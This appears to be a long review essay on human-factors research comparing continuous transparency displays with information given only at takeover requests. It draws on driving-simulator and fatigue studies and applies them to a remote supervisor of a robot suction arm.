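### Why some continuous displays make people wait

Seppelt and Lee (2019), in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, reported a clearer advantage for continuous information. They tested 48 drivers in a simulator with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed or a set distance to the car ahead. In the first experiment, they compared discrete warnings with a display that continuously showed how close the cruise control was to its operating limits. Drivers with the continuous display relied on the system more appropriately, understood it better and more often responded to failures proactively. In the second, they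 compared visual, auditory and combined versions, and the combined version did best. They concluded that such systems should inform drivers rather than only alert them.

The idea goes back to Seppelt's 2009 dissertation, *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback*. She argued that conditions on the road and inside the automation change together, which makes it hard for drivers to track what the automation can handle, so a display should show how the current situation affects the automation's capability. Unlike a discrete warning, this continuous information gives drivers a chance to act before the automation reaches a limit. The same confound, extra time, could therefore explain part of the increase in proactive responses. It is less likely to explain drivers' better understanding of the system.

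The second Toronto experiment found that a similar display could have the opposite effect. He, Kanaan and Donmez, in *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, split 24 novice and 24 experienced drivers evenly among three displays. The simplest showed only whether the automation was on. The second projected green bars onto the road to show how hard the car ahead could brake before the cruise control could no longer handle it, and gave a takeover request with beeps when braking exceeded that limit. The third added a small map of the surrounding traffic, which stayed on throughout the drive. Each driver met eight developing conflicts, such as a car boxed in behind a slow truck and about to change lanes. Four of the conflicts required the driver to act.

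He and colleagues looked for anticipation, meaning that the driver acted or prepared to act before the conflict became unmistakable. The odds of anticipating were 2.6 times as high with the traffic map as with the simplest display. With the capability bars and request but no map, they were only about a quarter as high as with the simplest display, and nobody in that group acted early in any of the conflicts. These drivers also took longer to notice the cues on the road, and once the cues had appeared they spent more of their time on the tablet than either of the other groups.

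Continuous information about the automation's limits made drivers more proactive in one experiment and less so in the other. The takeover request may account for the difference. Seppelt and Lee describe a comparison in which continuous information replaced warnings. The Toronto drivers had both, and their takeover request never failed, so they could safely ignore the bars and wait for the beeps. He et al. likewise suspect that drivers left the monitoring to the display. The drivers in Hopkins's thesis, who kept their hands off the wheel until the beep, also fit this explanation. For the supervisor of the arm, a dependable takeover request at fifty seconds may weaken her reason to watch the pump curve at twenty.

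The traffic map apparently overcame this, because drivers who had it anticipated the most even though they also had a perfect takeover request. The map showed drivers what was about to happen, which gave them something to act on, whereas the capability bars showed whether the cruise control could cope at that moment.

In the conflicts that required action, drivers with the map kept the longest minimum gap to the other vehicle, followed by those with the bars and request, then those with the simplest display. The bars and request therefore made drivers safer when they had to act, even though they discouraged anticipation. In the conflicts that the automation could handle, however, the group with bars and no map had the shortest gaps. Across both kinds of conflict, experienced drivers kept longer gaps with the map than with either other display, while novices showed no significant benefit on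 this measure. The result for experienced drivers is relevant to robots because many supervisors will be trained for the job.

The request and its beeps were the same with and without the map, so this experiment comes closer than the Iowa one to showing what visible information adds. It still can't separate the effect of visibility from that of early notice. The map showed only road users relevant to a conflict and their possible paths, so a new symbol could itself act as a warning. Also, no group got the map only when the request came.

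Drivers didn't prefer the display that helped them most. They found the automation more satisfying with just the bars and request than with the map added. In Iowa, too, trust and comfort were highest with the request alone. A company that picks the screen its supervisors say they like best might well pick the one that prepares them least.

### The cost of watching

A continuous display has to be worth the attention it takes during the long periods when nothing goes wrong. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, tested ways of showing drivers an automated car's uncertainty, starting with a humanlike visual display in the instrument cluster. It improved situation awareness and brought drivers' trust closer to the level the automation warranted, but drivers had to keep glancing at it and felt they were working harder.

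Kunze then built a display that drivers could perceive without looking directly at it, and compared it with the first one in a simulator. Drivers made fewer monitoring glances and reported less effort, while the benefits for trust and driving performance remained. At least part of the extra effort therefore came from having to look directly at the display, and designers can reduce it without hiding the uncertainty. A further experiment displayed uncertainty separately for different functions of the car, and its results suggested that workload is the main concern when a display gets more detailed.

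Van den Beukel and colleagues report the least encouraging result for continuous displays. They compared three designs in a simulator where drivers supervised a partly automated car and sometimes had to intervene. The first gave only acoustic warnings, so it is the closest to a handover-only design. The second added status information and warnings behind the steering wheel. The third used lights to direct attention outside the car and vibrated the seat when the driver had to intervene. The lights helped drivers detect hazards and raised their situation awareness in some scenarios, but neither the second nor the third design led to better interventions than acoustic warnings alone.

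The researchers suspect that the signals in the third concept annoyed people enough to cancel out any benefit, though that wouldn't explain why the status information didn't help either. They concluded that supervising and intervening benefit from different interface features. That fits the Iowa results, where the silent bar got drivers to look up sooner but didn't demonstrably shorten takeover time.

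The simulators may have made continuous displays look more useful than they would be on a real job. Drivers in the Iowa study who had the bar display faced eight failures and four false alarms in 40 minutes, or an event every three or four minutes on average. Each six-minute drive in the Hopkins study had two failures. A person who expects trouble that often has a good reason to check the display. A supervisor whose robot arm stalls once a week would have to keep checking through hundreds of lifts between stalls, and would probably stop.

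### What changes with a robot

All of these experiments used simulated cars, and supervising a robot differs in three ways that matter. The first is the person's task. In the Iowa and Hopkins experiments, the right response was nearly always to take the wheel and steer back into the lane, so drivers hardly needed to know why the automation had failed. The arm's supervisor has to choose between resuming, holding and lowering, and the right choice depends partly on why the arm stopped. Driving experiments may therefore underestimate the value of detailed information, whether it arrives early or with the takeover request.

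They may also overestimate the value of a few seconds' notice, since many robots can stop and wait for the person, unlike a car at speed.

The last difference is that a driver can look up and see the road even when the instrument panel shows only a green icon, whereas a remote supervisor may have no view of the robot except her screen. In that case, a handover-only design would hide the robot's surroundings as well as its reasoning, so she would have more to catch up on after the request than any of these drivers did.

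## How much can a person learn once the takeover has begun?

People can usually take back control within a few seconds of a takeover request, but they often need longer to understand the situation, sometimes 20 seconds or more. Giving information only at handover works only if the supervisor has time to do both.

### Six steps in eighteen seconds

When the suction arm stalls, its grip will last at least another 30 seconds, and lowering the housing to the shelf takes 12. To be safe, the supervisor has to start lowering it within 18 seconds of the request. In that time she has to:

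1. notice the request over whatever else she is doing
2. look at the robot's screen
3. take in the scene, including where the load is and what is under it
4. understand the failure well enough to see that "resume" will not help
5. decide whether to resume, hold or lower
6. act, which includes finding the right control

She can do some of these steps at the same time and skip others, for example by hitting "resume" without understanding the failure. Speeding up one step doesn't always speed up the rest. The Iowa drivers whose tablet went black looked up sooner but took control later.

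The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) collects earlier measurements of how long drivers need for different parts of this process.

| What people had to do | Time |
|---|---|
| Get the gist of a scene | Within 1 second |
| Shift attention from a film on a mounted tablet to the road | Less than 2 seconds |
| Take back control on a real road | About 3 seconds on average |
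| Take back control after using a tablet | 5 to 8 seconds |
| Feel secure enough to drive, in a simulator | About 12 seconds |
| Reproduce the layout of traffic on a three-lane road | 7 to 20 seconds |
| Judge the speed of other cars relative to their own | 20 seconds or more |

These times come from different experiments, so they can't be added up to give the length of a takeover. The two longest come from people who only watched videos of traffic and then answered from memory. A driver who also has to put down a tablet and reach for the wheel might need longer. The arm's supervisor may have less to take in than a driver in traffic, since she needs to check only one load, one shelf and anyone nearby. Eighteen seconds could be enough for her if finding the right camera view doesn't take five of them.

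### Taking control before understanding

The Department for Transport's own experiment shows that there can be a large gap between taking control of a car and understanding the situation. The researchers analyzed data from 87 drivers in simulators at University College London and Loughborough University. The car drove itself along a motorway for two to four minutes while the driver watched a film, played Tetris, read a magazine, solved a puzzle, drank water, pretended to eat popcorn or did nothing. Then a beep sounded and a message told the driver to take control.

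The message gave no reason, so drivers had to work out for themselves whether to slow down for upcoming roadworks or speed up because a traffic jam had cleared. They had up to 30 seconds, and the researchers had told them to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so."

Some drivers took longer than 10 seconds, the time United Nations rules allow for the first approved type of self-driving car. Drivers with a phone often took over quickly but carried on with the film or game as they started to drive. In the London simulator, pressing a pedal or turning the wheel by more than five degrees counted as taking over, so a driver could record a short takeover time while still thinking about Tetris.

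Drivers rarely checked their mirrors after the takeover request. They looked mostly at the road and the speedometer, and some looked at the car's screen. The researchers suspect that drivers didn't know where to find the information they needed, and recommend that the screen explain the reason for each request more clearly. This supports giving details at the handover instead of a bare request, although the experiment didn't test such a screen.

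People given more time to take over don't necessarily use it to learn more. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) gave 37 drivers in a simulator 4, 8 or 12 seconds' notice before the car stopped driving itself, with a countdown on the screen. On average, the drivers took control after about 2.7, 3.4 and 3.7 seconds, so tripling the notice delayed them by only one second. The amount of notice also had no significant effect on how widely they looked around or how often they looked at mirrors, road signs and the speedometer.

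The drivers may have been right not to wait, because there was no hazard ahead in this experiment and they could take the wheel first and look around afterwards. The arm's supervisor can't safely act before looking if her first action is to press "resume". The instructions may also have mattered. The British drivers were allowed to wait until they felt ready, and some took more than 10 seconds. A supervisor who has learned that faster responses are better will probably use even less of the time she has.

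### What people pick up from a takeover request

The experiments so far tested how quickly people took over, with little or no explanation from the car. Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether more information in the request helps people understand the scene. They showed 225 people online a 61-second video of an automated car approaching roadworks, and did not ask them to drive. Eight of the nine groups got a takeover request at 50 seconds, which left 11 seconds to learn from it, and the ninth got no request.

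The eight designs combined four levels of detail with two ways of presenting it, on the screen alone or on the screen with a spoken message. All eight included a warning sound. Afterwards, people answered four questions: how many people were on the construction site, what the speed limit was there, whether their car had passed a truck, and what color the car in front was. The table gives the average number of correct answers. The group without a request averaged 1.72.

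| Main content of the request | Screen only | Screen and voice |
|---|---|---|
| The need to take over, with a countdown | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| The reason for the takeover | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Distance, nearby vehicles and speed limit | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| Highlights on objects in the road scene | 1.72 | 1.84 |

The groups given the more abstract requests, in the top two rows, scored lower on the questions than the group given no request, and those given the most specific designs scored little better than it. No two groups differed reliably. The most specific designs did make people feel better informed. On SART, people who saw the highlights without a spoken message rated their awareness at 22.5 on average, against 16.0 for those who got no request, although the two groups had the same average score on the questions.

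Colley and colleagues conclude that telling people they need to take over is enough. Their experiment doesn't support this for someone who has been doing other work. They instructed participants to follow the whole journey attentively, so participants had 50 seconds to take in the road before any request appeared. Some of the questions were also about details that a driver about to enter roadworks hardly needs, such as the color of the car in front.

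The speed limit matters more. In two of the groups whose takeover request included the limit, 64% of people remembered it, compared with 8% in a group whose request gave only the reason for the takeover. So people can pick up a specific fact within 11 seconds if the screen shows it, but being shown the limit didn't help them notice other things around them.

Greatbatch, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Driver Responses During Manual Takeovers from Automated Vehicles*, tested a situation closer to a real takeover. They put 21 drivers in a virtual-reality car that drove itself at 55 mph while they counted the letter "a" on a screen in the center console. After 30 to 90 seconds, the car signaled them to take over. In most drives, an obstacle such as a stopped car blocked the lane, and they had five seconds to avoid it. Another car was always behind them and one more was in a blind spot,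 so changing into the wrong lane would cause a crash.

The researchers compared a simple icon in the instrument panel with two graphics on a head-up display, which puts information in the driver's line of sight. One colored the road itself green where a lane was free and red where it was not. The other gave the same information on a small overhead map of the car and its surroundings.

| Measure | Icon | Colored lanes | Map |
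|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first response | 2.0 s | 1.6 s | 1.7 s |
| Smallest time left before a collision | 2.1 s | 2.5 s | 2.3 s |
| Awareness score | 79% | 83% | 81% |

Drivers responded sooner with either of the head-up graphics and kept a bigger margin from the obstacle. But their scores on the SAGAT awareness questions after each drive did not differ significantly between displays. The scores may have been too high to improve much, because the traffic was similar in all 30 drives and drivers could learn to expect a car behind them. Drivers took the correct action in 84.4% of the drives, and this rate did not differ significantly between displays either, but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a very large one.

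The icon was also lower down than the graphics and didn't tell drivers which lane was free. Either difference could explain why drivers responded faster with the graphics. If the lane information did help, it may have done so without improving drivers' understanding, because a driver who sees one green lane and one red lane can steer to safety without knowing why the green lane is safe. A green outline around the shelf might work the same way for the arm's supervisor, and she would respond just as fast if the robot's camera had missed the glassware and the outline was wrong.

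Neither experiment found a reliable gain in general awareness from information that appeared with the takeover request. Both suggest that people can quickly use facts that bear directly on what they have to do. A handover screen should therefore show those facts first and the rest of the scene later.

### Forty words take ten seconds

Suppose the arm's takeover request comes with this message:

"The arm stopped because the gripper seal is probably leaking. The pump is at full speed. Suction may fail in 30 to 50 seconds. No route to the bench is short enough. The proposed action is to lower the housing to the shelf."

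A supervisor who reads 240 words a minute, or four a second, needs ten seconds to read the 40-word message. She must start lowering the housing within 18 seconds, which leaves eight to notice the request, find the screen, check the shelf and decide. That is possible but tight, and rereading even one sentence would leave her less time. At the same reading speed, a driver with five seconds, as in the virtual-reality experiment, would have read only 20 words before reaching the obstacle.

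The message also delays her by putting the proposed action last. A better one would begin "Lower to shelf. Seal leaking, 30 seconds of grip left." Those ten words take two and a half seconds to read, and she can read the other details afterward if she has time. The time left should count down on the screen, because by the time she finishes reading the long message, "30 to 50 seconds" has become 20 to 40.

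Speaking the message aloud would let her look at the arm while she listens, but people may wait for a message to finish before they act. Colley and colleagues describe a simulator study in which a few participants waited for a warning sound to end before they took control, and crashed. In another experiment they describe, drivers felt more comfortable but took over more slowly when the car displayed the word "Fog" as a reason. Even one word may slow a takeover, so each extra sentence in the message needs a good reason.

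### When the robot can stop and wait

The same message is much less of a problem when the person has more time. Under the United Nations rules, the car brings itself to a safe stop if the person doesn't take over within 10 seconds, so a slow reader isn't left in a moving car that nobody is driving.

A robot that can stop safely gives its supervisor the same protection, and often more time to think. If the arm had a mechanical clamp instead of a suction cup, the designer could even make sure that she understood the failure before she could act. Colley and colleagues suggest that a car could ask the driver about an object in the scene before letting her take control. Similarly, the robot's screen could ask the supervisor what is on the shelf before unlocking the "lower" button, but a suction cup might lose its grip while she answered.

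A robot that can stop may still be unable to wait safely. A drone that hovers while its operator reads drains its battery, and a robot that stops in a doorway may block someone's way out. The suction arm could give its operator more time by lowering the housing by itself before asking for help, but it would first have to confirm that the shelf was clear. A designer who relies on stopping should therefore check how long the robot can hold each position it might stop in, and not count on more time than that.

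The amount of notice can also vary with the situation. Gomaa and colleagues propose an adaptive system with longer time budgets and head-up displays for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings, and shorter budgets with displays lower down for hazardous takeovers in simple ones. These rules come from experiments with fixed settings, so they still need to be tested in a system that adapts.

Their own results also give reasons for doubt. In a second experiment, 29 drivers had seven seconds to take over before a collision. They missed 15 requests on a tablet beside the steering wheel but only three on a head-up display, and the head-up display had a clear speed advantage only in the simpler surroundings. This is hard to reconcile with using the lower display for hazards in those surroundings. Gomaa and colleagues also recommend 12 seconds' notice in complex surroundings, partly because drivers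 looked at traffic signs more often there, but according to their results section, drivers looked at signs more in the simpler surroundings.

A robot can give longer notice only if it detects the problem before a takeover is needed. If the arm's seal had burst instead of leaking slowly, no adaptive rule could have warned the supervisor earlier.

### The best case for waiting

Handover-only information has one clear advantage over continuous transparency because it requires no attention before the request. The supervisor doesn't need to have noticed the pump speeding up or to remember when it started. This advantage matters most when takeovers are rare.

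Information delivered at the handover can also be current and specific to the failure. If a seal is leaking, the robot can leave out battery charge, joint temperatures and other unrelated readings, which a continuous display shows because its designer must prepare for every possible problem. The robot can present what matters as a written briefing, a short replay or labels on the camera image. A continuous display can add the same message when the robot requests a takeover, so the designer can provide it without hiding everything until then.

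All of this depends on the automation detecting the failure, since a silent failure produces no request and so no information. To write a useful message, the robot must also identify what went wrong. But people often have to take over because the automation can't interpret the situation, so its explanation may be least reliable when the supervisor most needs it. Colley and colleagues point out that a car with all the relevant information might be able to drive through the roadworks itself.

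A falling suction reading on the arm could mean a leaking seal, a split hose or a faulty sensor. If the sensor is wrong and the grip is fine, lowering the housing wastes a little time. If the seal is leaking but the robot diagnoses a faulty sensor and proposes "resume", the supervisor may drop the housing by accepting. She could catch that mistake if the handover screen also showed the suction and pump readings from the last minute, but she would have to read them and question the robot's diagnosis within the same 18 seconds.

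## How much of the benefit lasts when the supervisor stops looking?

Much of the benefit probably disappears once the supervisor turns to something else. Even if a continuous display stays on for a whole shift, a supervisor who isn't looking at it can rely only on what she remembers from her last look.

People can also miss a display that is right in front of them. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) recounts the crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet in Florida. All three crew members were busy with a broken light bulb and did not realize that the plane was losing altitude, although a cockpit shows the altitude continuously.

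### Attention over a long shift

Hinss and colleagues review experiments in which people worked on one task for a long time. The table shows how long each task lasted, which is not necessarily when performance began to fall.

| What got worse | Length of the task |
|---|---|
| Attention while driving | 20 minutes |
| Deliberately directed attention | 35 minutes |
| Speed and accuracy in tracking a target while responding to other stimuli | 63 minutes |
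| Speed and accuracy in a test of visual attention | 150 minutes |
| Speed and accuracy when switching between tasks | 60 to 180 minutes |

The 35-minute experiment is the most relevant to the choice of display. People got worse at directing their attention deliberately, but striking events still caught it as well as before. A supervisor needs deliberate attention to notice a slowly climbing pump curve, but a loud takeover request catches her attention without it. If the result carries over to robot supervision, fatigue should impair supervisors more with the continuous design than with the handover-only one.

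Takeover requests can also become less effective over time. Hinss and colleagues describe how workers in health care, mining and construction became desensitized to safety alerts after repeated exposure. A robot that often asks for help unnecessarily could desensitize its supervisor in the same way.

A supervisor who has other work must also switch tasks when the request comes. In several experiments, switching became slower and less accurate as people tired, though in another, fatigue worsened performance without making the switch itself harder. People switched more easily when they got a cue or had time to prepare, which favors early notice.

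Very tired people may fail to act. In one experiment, professional train drivers worked two simulated eight-hour shifts. When moderately tired, they did too much, such as braking more than they had to. When extremely tired, they no longer made these errors but failed to do many things they should have done. Other fatigued people explored a complex computer interface less systematically. The arm's supervisor might therefore leave the pump curve unread at the end of a shift, even with nothing else to do.

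These experiments tested attention and fatigue, not displays of a robot's reasoning. The experiments on such displays were much shorter than a shift. The drives in the Iowa and Hopkins experiments lasted 40 minutes at most, and frequent failures presumably helped keep people alert, so neither can show whether a continuous display still helps in the sixth hour of a shift.

A long session could also favor the continuous design, because a supervisor with no other work might get drowsy sooner with only a green light to watch than with curves.

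### A bar beside a video

A second task can take attention away long before fatigue does. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, studied 215 people in a driving simulator. A simulated car drove itself while they watched entertaining videos on a head-up display. Each person had one of four versions:

- Video only: the display gave no information about the automation.
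- Bars: animated bars beside the video grew and changed from green through yellow to red as the automation became less certain that it could handle the situation.
- Interruption: when uncertainty was high, the words "check environment" replaced the picture while the sound continued. The picture returned when uncertainty fell.
- Bars and interruption: the display combined the two.

People monitored the road less well with the bars alone than with the video-only version. The interruptions led people to switch their attention between the road and the video, and they switched more when they also had the bars. As one hazard developed, people with both features looked up sooner than those with interruptions alone, and checked the road again about five seconds later.

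*Evaluating Head-Up Display Designs for Conditional Automated Driving*, a summary by Seeing Machines, where two of the researchers work, offers an explanation. People who had only the bars seemed distracted by them but ignored the implied suggestion to check their surroundings. The bars may also have reassured people, because seeing green at the edge of the video may feel like having already checked the road.

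The interruptions did not noticeably spoil the video. People in all four groups remembered similar amounts of it, and their usability ratings did not differ. However, the study measured where people looked but not how well they took over. Seeing Machines suggests the better monitoring could improve takeovers, but says this needs further research.

The result is a problem for continuous transparency because the interruptions got people to look at the road using only the words "check environment", which don't describe the automation's state or reasoning. The bars helped only when combined with the interruptions. Kunze had already warned that people have to look straight at existing uncertainty displays, so those busy with something else would probably miss changes.

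A more demanding display can attract attention. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues showed uncertainty as a heartbeat, but according to Gerber and colleagues, this interfered with people's other task, so drivers might switch it off.

The arm's designer could use the same interruption, pausing the supervisor's other work when the pump speeds up at twenty seconds. The supervisor could easily tolerate this while watching a training video, but if she were steering a second robot, the interruption could itself cause an accident.

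### Eyes near the road, hands in practice

Designers can also try to keep a person ready without telling her anything about the automation. In *Keeping the driver in the loop in conditionally automated driving*, Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues (2021) tested two ways of doing this with 88 BMW employees in a simulator. One was to keep drivers' eyes close to the road, and the other was to have them drive by hand now and then.

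During a 13-minute drive, a symbol appeared every second and drivers pressed a button whenever it was a number. Some saw the symbols on the windshield, in line with the road, and others on a tablet near the gear shift. In each group, about half the drivers also had to take over four times in harmless situations and drive by hand for at least 30 seconds. For the rest, the car drove itself throughout. At the end, two crashed cars appeared behind a curve, and every driver had 4.8 seconds to avoid them.

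Drivers who had the symbols on the windshield put their hands on the wheel sooner (p = 0.041). The windshield display and the recent practice both led drivers to switch off the automation sooner and steer more steadily. Drivers with both the display and the practice switched off the automation 0.55 seconds sooner than drivers with neither, and their steering angle varied 37% less.

Drivers who had only one of the two measures did not differ reliably from those who had neither. But each group had only 19 to 25 drivers, so these comparisons could easily have missed a modest benefit. When the researchers pooled the groups to test each measure separately, they found that each had an effect and saw no sign that either effect depended on the other measure.

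The practical benefit is less certain. At 130 km/h, 0.55 seconds is about 20 meters of travel, but the eight crashes were spread roughly evenly across the four groups. The researchers also excluded 52 of the 140 people they recruited, 41 because of simulator errors and 11 because the attempt to control where they looked had failed. Excluding those 11 makes sense when testing the effect of looking near the road, but a designer has to account for supervisors who will look elsewhere regardless of the screen's design.

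All the drivers had rehearsed the four harmless takeovers before the main drive, so they already knew how to take over. The benefit of practice therefore probably came from having driven by hand in the last few minutes. The arm's supervisor could get similar practice by occasionally doing a lift herself. She has 18 seconds to start lowering the housing, so half a second would make little difference, but steadier control would help with an 18-kilogram load.

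Such practice must not make takeover requests seem unimportant. Dillmann and colleagues warn that repeated takeovers for no apparent reason could make drivers respond less to a critical request. A scheduled practice lift would avoid this because the robot wouldn't have to send a false request.

### How long one look stays current

Even a supervisor who looks regularly can have outdated knowledge when a takeover begins. The following calculation is an invented illustration. Suppose the robot's state changes at random at an average rate r, and the supervisor looks every T seconds. At a random moment, the time t since her last look is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. The chance that nothing has changed during that time is e^(−rt). Averaging this over all values of t gives the chance that the last state she saw is still current:

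(1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

If a robot's state changes once every 30 seconds on average, r is 1/30 per second. The table compares this robot with one whose state changes once every ten minutes.

| Time between looks | One change per 30 seconds | One change per 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 85% | 99% |
| 60 seconds | 43% | 95% |
| 120 seconds | 25% | 91% |

A look every minute is ample for the slow robot, but leaves the supervisor of the fast one wrong more often than right.

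The calculation assumes that changes are independent and equally likely at any time. It also assumes that the supervisor looks at even intervals, takes in the whole state correctly each time and forgets nothing. In the calculation, every change makes her knowledge wrong, the state never changes back to what she saw, and the takeover can come at any moment, regardless of when she last looked or when the state last changed.

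Some of these assumptions are too favorable to her. People rarely look at even intervals, and if she looked at random times with the same average gap, the formula would become 1/(1 + rT). For the fast robot, the chances would fall to 75%, 33% and 20%. Forgetting would lower them further.

Other assumptions are too strict, because a supervisor who saw a trend can use what she remembers to predict what will happen later. If she saw the pump speeding up at twenty-five seconds, the exact reading would soon be out of date, but she could still expect trouble at fifty. A curve or forecast may therefore stay useful longer than a status light, even if she sees each only once.

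The assumption about when the takeover comes is the least realistic, since a robot usually asks for help because something has changed. If the arm's seal starts to leak 30 seconds before the takeover request, a supervisor who looks every ten seconds is certain to look during that time. The chance is 50% for one who looks every minute and 25% for one who looks every two minutes. A supervisor who does look also has to notice the leak.

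Outdated knowledge is most dangerous when the supervisor doesn't realize it is outdated. Suppose she checks the screen ten seconds into the lift, sees normal suction and an empty shelf, and goes back to her other work. By the time the arm stalls, the seal is leaking and a colleague has put glassware on the shelf. If she trusts what she saw earlier, she may press "resume" while the seal is leaking, or lower the housing onto the glassware.

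A supervisor who hasn't looked at the screen at all knows she has to read it first. Reading it takes a few of her 18 seconds, but it keeps her from acting on a false belief. The full confidence bar in the Iowa silent failures could give drivers a similar false belief.

### Cues felt on the skin

A vibration can alert the supervisor to a change without her having to look. *Buzz Buzz*, Pandey's 2021 doctoral thesis at Rice University, tested this with 134 students who played the phone game Fruit Ninja while a simulated car drove itself for 16 minutes. Half wore a band on the upper arm with five vibration patterns, one each for an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road and a closed road ahead. The band vibrated 25 seconds before the event.

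| Average per student | With vibrations | Without vibrations |
|---|---|---|
| Events identified, out of five | 4.33 | 3.25 |
| Looks at the simulator screen | 36 | 134 |
| Game score | 120 | 109 |

Students with the band identified more events while looking up far less often, and the difference in game scores was not significant. They did not find the vibrations disruptive.

But the awareness test partly measured whether students could decode the vibrations. For those with the band, the screen went blank 20 seconds before the event, so they could answer many of the questions just by remembering what the pattern meant. The others had to rely on what they could see before their screen went blank, one second before the car reacted. The vibrations gave no clear advantage in identifying roadworks, probably because the roadworks pattern felt too much like the one for an animal.

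Looking up less often could also be a problem. Over 16 minutes, students without the band looked up about every 7 seconds on average, and those with it about every 26. If a fact that had no vibration pattern changed every 30 seconds, then by the formula for evenly spaced looks, their knowledge of it would be current about 89% of the time without the band and 67% with it. The band could therefore make people better informed about the five events but worse informed about everything else. In a silent failure, the band would stay still and they would probably be looking at the game. Pandey did not test any takeovers, so we can't tell from the thesis which of these effects would matter more.

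Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to robot supervision in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*. Eighteen people monitored a simulated ground vehicle or drone as up to three other vehicles approached it. They used camera views on three large monitors, a vest that vibrated to show the direction of each approaching vehicle, or both. After each trial, they rated their situation awareness on SART.

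| Average SART score | Screens only | Vest only | Screens and vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

(The text of the paper gives 23.7 for the ground vehicle with screens and vest, but the component scores fit the 25.5 in its table.)

Across both vehicles, people rated their awareness higher with the vest, whether or not they also had the screens. Workload did not differ significantly. The awareness result is surprising because people with only the vest had their screens off and could see nothing, yet they felt more aware than people watching four camera views.

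The vest may have made the situation clearer because it pointed out the approaching vehicles, while people with only the screens had to find them. That advantage would come from the information itself, so arrows on the screens might have worked just as well. But people using only the vest couldn't know what they were missing, which makes self-ratings a poor test. Participants reported the number, positions and order of the approaching vehicles after each trial, but Wang and colleagues analyzed only the ratings of awareness and workload, not the accuracy of these reports.

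The experiment also doesn't test whether a vest can regain a supervisor's attention after it has wandered, because participants had no second task and a sound announced each hazard. The session lasted up to two hours but consisted of 18 short trials with breaks, so it can't show what happens during a long, uneventful shift either.

For the arm's supervisor, a vibration at twenty seconds would work much like an early chime, but she could notice it even in a noisy factory. With a few distinct patterns, she could also know whether the problem was the grip, the route or a person nearby before she turned to the screen. She would have to learn them first, and some of Pandey's students still found two patterns too similar after 15 minutes of training and testing.

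## How much can a display show before understanding slows?

A supervisor who looks at the robot's screen at the right moment still has to make sense of it. Extra detail often slows her down, but it can also help her choose correctly. How much longer the better choice takes varies between experiments, and none of them supports a general limit on how much a screen can show.

### Finding, interpreting and looking away

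Extra detail can make the supervisor take longer to find and interpret the right item, and it can draw her attention away from the robot.

The first delay, extra search time, is easy to estimate. Suppose the suction arm's supervisor needs the grip forecast and checks the items on her screen one by one, at an assumed 25 milliseconds each. If the designer adds 40 items and she has to check them all, she needs 40 × 0.025 = 1 second more. If the forecast could be anywhere on the screen and she stops when she finds it, she will check about half of the extra items on average, which takes half a second. She will lose almost no time if the forecast is always in the same corner or is the only red number on a gray screen.

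Interpretation usually takes longer. The arm's 40-word message took ten seconds to read, ten times as long as checking 40 items at the assumed rate. The supervisor also has to make sense of what she reads. A pump speed of 94% means little to her unless she knows that the pump normally runs at 60%.

The third drawback is harder to notice because it affects something other than the display. In Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, 24 US Army aviators did four tasks at once in a simple cockpit simulation. They kept a drifting circle on a target, managed fuel, answered radio calls, and pressed a button within five seconds whenever a light came on. An automated assistant could take over a task when the workload got too high.

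When the display showed the assistant's state and reasons, the aviators had a higher workload (p = 0.002) and did worse at monitoring the lights than with a sparser display. They were also worse at understanding the situation and anticipating what would come next (p = 0.005). The researchers had expected the more detailed display to reduce workload and improve awareness. They recommend sparse displays by default, with more detail only in selected phases or on demand.

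Control passed from the person to the automation in this experiment, so the results can't show how a dense display affects a person taking over. The display also explained the assistant and told the aviators little about the fuel or the lights. A display of the arm's suction might add less to the supervisor's work, because she has to watch the suction anyway.

Each look at a continuous display takes a little of the supervisor's time, but she can learn where everything is before anything goes wrong. A screen that appears only at the handover needs to be sparser, unless she has practiced with it, because she has to find and interpret everything on it within her 18 seconds.

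### Judging an agent's plans

In most experiments where people judge an agent's decisions, they do better with more detail. The results are mixed on whether the extra detail slows them down.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, asked people to direct a mixed group of simulated unmanned vehicles. An agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative for every mission. Each person completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent, so someone who always accepted the first choice would have been right 62.5% of the time.

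In Mercado and colleagues' study, performance improved as transparency increased, and neither workload nor response time rose. This is the most encouraging result for detailed displays, but they contrast it with earlier research, in which better performance came with more workload and slower responses.

A later experiment by Stowers and colleagues (2020), described in Wang's *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design* (2023), fits the earlier pattern. People again judged an agent's plans for several drones, and with additional information they gave more correct responses but took longer to respond. The added accuracy is worth the delay for a supervisor with minutes to spare, but for the arm's supervisor that depends on how many seconds the extra information takes.

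Both experiments tested people's responses to plans. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) came closer to professional supervision by having 34 ship's navigators interpret a system that steers a ship by itself to avoid collisions and shallow water. Van de Merwe explains in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* that such systems are meant for ships whose supervisors sit at a remote station and take over when necessary.

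The experiment used 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. Its four levels of transparency differed in how much the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. With more transparency, the navigators' awareness improved and their mental workload did not rise. But they took longer to comprehend the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed its reasoning, a delay that measuring workload alone would have missed.

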